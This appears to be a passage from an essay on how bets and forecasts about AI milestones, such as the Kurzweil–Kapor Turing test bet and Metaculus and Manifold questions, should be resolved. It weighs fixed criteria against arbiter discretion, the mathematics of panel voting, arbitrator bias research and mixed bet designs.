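Kaplow also distinguishes when criteria are set from how detailed they are. When people compare a crude rule with a careful standard, the rule's errors come from its crudeness, but people often blame them on its having been written in advance. Manifold's yearly poll leaves everything to later judgment but is crude because it has only one question, while the Kurzweil–Kapor rules are both fixed and detailed. More detail can prevent errors without giving anyone discretion, but only if the author knows which details will matter.

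### The argument for fixed criteria

Metaculus advises question writers to leave little room for discretion. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. A forecast is useful only if all the forecasters are answering the same question.
2. Fixed criteria give them the same question, and an arbiter's discretion does not.
3. People who accept a criterion beforehand have no grounds for disputing the result.
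4. The criterion will still stand for the intended event when the time comes.

The first premise is too strong, because forecasters only need to be answering roughly the same question. For example, the two arbiters of the Math Olympiad market had predicted slightly different things, but traders evidently agreed well enough on what a gold medal meant, since the price jumped as soon as OpenAI announced its result.

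Fixed wording does not help on points it leaves open. The Kurzweil–Kapor rules, for example, do not specify how many trials a machine must pass, so two people who have read them carefully may be forecasting different events.

Bryan Caplan, an economist who often bets on his opinions, defends the third premise in *Truth Serum*. He thinks a bet is good evidence because both sides consented to the measure, so a loser who later claims to have "really won" only looks ridiculous. But two people can consent to the same words and still disagree about how to read them. *Spirits vs terms as arbitration norms*, a post on LessWrong, describes a bet made on a trip to Brazil about how to say "peanut butter" in Portuguese. The writer had been teaching a friend words every day and took the bet to be about those words. The friend held to the exact phrasing and was sure a third party would side with him. Weeks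 later they realised they had disagreed about how to judge bets in general. Kurzweil and Kapor could disagree in the same way if a brilliant machine failed their Turing test because it wouldn't lie.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Caplan's post quotes a complaint by the economist Julian Simon, who won a bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich about metal prices. As an analogy for human welfare, Simon offered to bet that athletes would do better at the next Olympics, and complained that his critics wanted to bet on the weather or the state of the track. Montezuma's Revenge has become a measure like the weather or the track, since a forecast about it now depends partly on whether anyone will bother to try the game.

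### The argument for discretion

The opposite case also has four premises:

1. Nobody can know years ahead which tests will distinguish the intended event from something less.
2. An arbiter who decides at the end will know.
3. The arbiter will apply the meaning that the bettors had in mind.
4. Forecasters can predict the arbiter well enough for their forecasts to be mainly about AI.

One objection to the first premise is that an author needs only one measure that lasts, and some measures do. A gold medal at the Math Olympiad meant much the same in 2025 as it had in 2021, when Yudkowsky and Christiano chose it, partly because the contest is for students and would continue without any interest from AI researchers. But nobody holds a similar contest for general intelligence, so the premise is more plausible for AGI.

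The second premise is right that an arbiter who decides late knows more about AI, but that arbiter also knows who will gain from each ruling. In 2002 Kurzweil and Kapor could have agreed on how to combine the trials without knowing whether the choice would change the result. By 2029 the committee will probably have a good idea whether it would.

Kokotajlo's bet is a problem for the third premise because Kumar may change the list of requirements. Even if he judges wisely in 2030, he could be deciding a question that neither bettor had in mind when the money changed hands.

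Forecasters can predict an arbiter's decisions only if they know enough about the person. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* required agreement by "industry experts" without naming any. One trader wanted to bet but refused those terms because he considered industry experts biased. A forecaster who doesn't know the arbiter cannot estimate the chances of a false yes or a false no, and without those estimates the market price is weak evidence about AI. Christiano was much easier to predict because he had published his rules before the contest.

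A long delay therefore does not favour discretion as clearly as Kaplow's analysis suggests, because although tests go out of date, arbiters also change their minds, leave or die. Relying on only a good test or only a trusted person is reasonable for a bet that ends next year, but not safe for one that ends in 2050.

### What voting adds

A panel reduces the harm that one member's mistake can do. Call a verdict right if it is the one the question's author would have given with full knowledge of the facts. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

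0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

Voting raises the accuracy from 70% to 78.4%. Now suppose that half the time all three share one judgment, perhaps because they have read the same misleading article. In those cases the panel is no better than a single judge, so its accuracy falls to

0.5 × 0.784 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.742

The table repeats the calculation for larger panels.

| Members | Always independent | One shared judgment half the time |
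|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 74.2% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 76.8% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 78.7% |
| 339, like LEAP's experts | Almost 100% | 85% |

Seven independent judges do better than 339 who share their judgment half the time. For the panel of three, removing the shared judgments adds 4.2 percentage points, while adding two members adds only 2.6. Kota's three language models shared so many mistakes that voting hardly helped. An organiser can reduce the problem by choosing members with different sources of information and asking for their votes before they talk. A common briefing, such as one Parallel's staff could write for their council, saves time but leaves every member with the same gaps in their information.

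Majority voting reduces accuracy if the judges are usually wrong. Three independent judges who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35% of the time. Judges could be usually wrong about AGI if experts came to use the term for something far more demanding than the forecasters had meant. The panel's rulings would then be very consistent but mostly wrong about the original question.

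### Do arbitrators favour the side that appoints them?

Commercial arbitration has long used panels like the Kurzweil–Kapor committee. All three arbitrators are supposed to be neutral, but *Blind Appointments in Arbitration* explains that practitioners agree arbitrators often lean towards the party that appointed them.

This may happen because a party chooses someone who already sympathises with its case (a selection effect), or because the appointment itself makes the arbitrator more sympathetic (an affiliation effect). The two are hard to separate using records of past cases, because parties don't choose arbitrators at random. Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, used an experiment to isolate the affiliation effect.

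Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators* summarises an experiment in which 266 arbitration professionals read a short description of an invented dispute. The researchers randomly assigned participants to be told either that one of the parties had appointed them or that the appointment was blind, meaning they would not know who had chosen them. Each participant then divided the costs of the arbitration between the parties. Those with a party appointment were about 20 percentage points more likely to make the other side pay.

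That is a large effect for one sentence about an imaginary appointment. But the participants were deciding costs, where arbitrators have a lot of freedom, not who should win. They also spent minutes on a survey instead of years on a case, and the experiment did not test how a whole panel would decide. In a companion experiment with 257 arbitrators, *The David Effect* (2017), Puig and Strezhnev found a different bias, which was that arbitrators were more likely to reimburse the legal costs of a state that had won against an investor if the state was poor. So even an arbiter whom neither side appointed may sympathize with one side.

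The Kurzweil–Kapor committee also uses discretion in its main decisions, such as whom to appoint as test judges. It goes further than arbitration in one respect, because Kurzweil intended the selection effect for the two members who represent the bettors when he wrote the rules.

Opposite biases of equal size may do little harm, though. Suppose that a neutral member makes the right decision 70% of the time, and that a bettor's appointee is 20 percentage points more likely to favour that bettor. If the right decision favours Kurzweil, his appointee makes it 90% of the time, Kapor's 50% and the neutral middle member 70%. The majority is then right 80% of the time, slightly more often than with three neutral members. If the two appointees always voted for their own side, the middle member would decide every case and accuracy would fall to 70%.

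A bias on only one side is worse. If Kurzweil's member leaned towards him by 20 points and the other two were neutral, the majority would be right 87% of the time when Kurzweil deserved to win the vote and 70% of the time when Kapor did. The dispute committee for Metaculus's weak-AGI question runs this kind of risk because the question's author chooses both experts who vote alongside him. Nobody else appoints a member who could balance any strong opinion he has about AGI.

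Blind appointment would remove the affiliation effect but not the selection effect. A reader of the Wolters Kluwer article doubted that it would work, because arbitrators could guess from the arguments who had appointed them. Blind appointment is impossible for a committee on which Kurzweil and Kapor may themselves sit, but the committee could avoid telling the test judges and foils which member had proposed them.

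### Mixed designs

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a bet from August 2026 that uses a fixed test and leaves almost nothing to the arbiter. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that inflation-adjusted US economic output per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year, by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against them. These odds imply a 20% chance of such growth. Official figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis decide the bet, and a neutral arbiter steps in only if the result is disputed or ambiguous, for instance because the bureau discontinues the series.

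The bettors agreed on the terms in a public exchange on X over two days, and closed several gaps as they went:

- Growth counts from the previous peak. If output fell from 100 to 88 in a recession and then recovered to 102, it would have grown by 16% but would be only 2% above the peak, so the fast-growth side would not win.
- The population includes only humans, even if official statistics one day count AI systems.
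- If the figure falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the bureau's third estimate.
- Later revisions do not reopen the bet.

This criterion took little effort to write because the bureau already measures output and will go on doing so for other reasons. In Kaplow's terms, someone else bears the cost of the rule. But the statistic measures growth rather than AI, so the fast-growth side could win because of something unrelated to AI, and AGI could arrive without raising output by 15% in any year. The bettors have also put off choosing the arbiter, which risks the same deadlock as finding a replacement for Kumar would, and no money is in escrow to put pressure on a side that stalls.

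The prediction market on AI-assisted work hours uses a similar design, and Metaculus's dispute committee is an older example. None of these reserve arbiters is known to have made a decision yet.

Few bettors name successors for their judges. Kurzweil and Kapor relied on an institution to appoint them, which works only while that institution is still operating. Nobody has yet had to test their bet's rules on succession. Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, argues that Long Bets should close down, partly because its website was unusable for long periods. A bettor who shares this worry could name two people and an organisation, in order, and specify that the bet is cancelled if none of them can serve.

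Practice verdicts would help forecasters predict how an arbiter will rule. Before anyone bets, the arbiter would read descriptions of, say, 40 imaginary AI systems and decide whether each is AGI. Suppose a forecaster regards 20 of them as AGI and the arbiter accepts 18 of those. The arbiter's chance of recognising AGI in this forecaster's sense would then be about 90%, though with so few cases it could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. The other 20 cases would give a similar estimate of how often the arbiter accepts systems that the forecaster would reject. The arbiter could judge the same cases again every year to show whether the standard had changed.

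No AI forecast appears to have used a full set of practice verdicts. Reeves's answers to traders and Christiano's rules for the Math Olympiad come close, and Christiano's rules left traders little to argue about, but both are general explanations rather than verdicts on a set of cases.

Published reasons would let people check whether an arbiter applied the agreed meaning or a new one. Long Bets requires both bettors to publish their arguments at the start and promises a public discussion of the outcome. Alexander published the winning pictures along with Gwern's opinion, so readers could judge the pictures for themselves. Parallel's council would not have had to explain its votes, and Manifold's moderators don't have to either.

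Publicity can distort the decisions of an arbiter who cares about looking fair. Klement and Neeman, in *Does Information About Arbitrators' Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy?* (2013), analyse arbitrators whom either party can veto. If the parties can see how often an arbitrator has ruled for each type of party, the arbitrator may sometimes make a wrong decision to avoid a record that looks one-sided. Reeves joked about the same temptation on Manifold. The danger is greatest for moderators and platform staff, who decide many markets and want people to keep trusting them. It is smaller for someone like Kumar, who has one bet to decide. A written explanation also gives readers more information than a count of who won.
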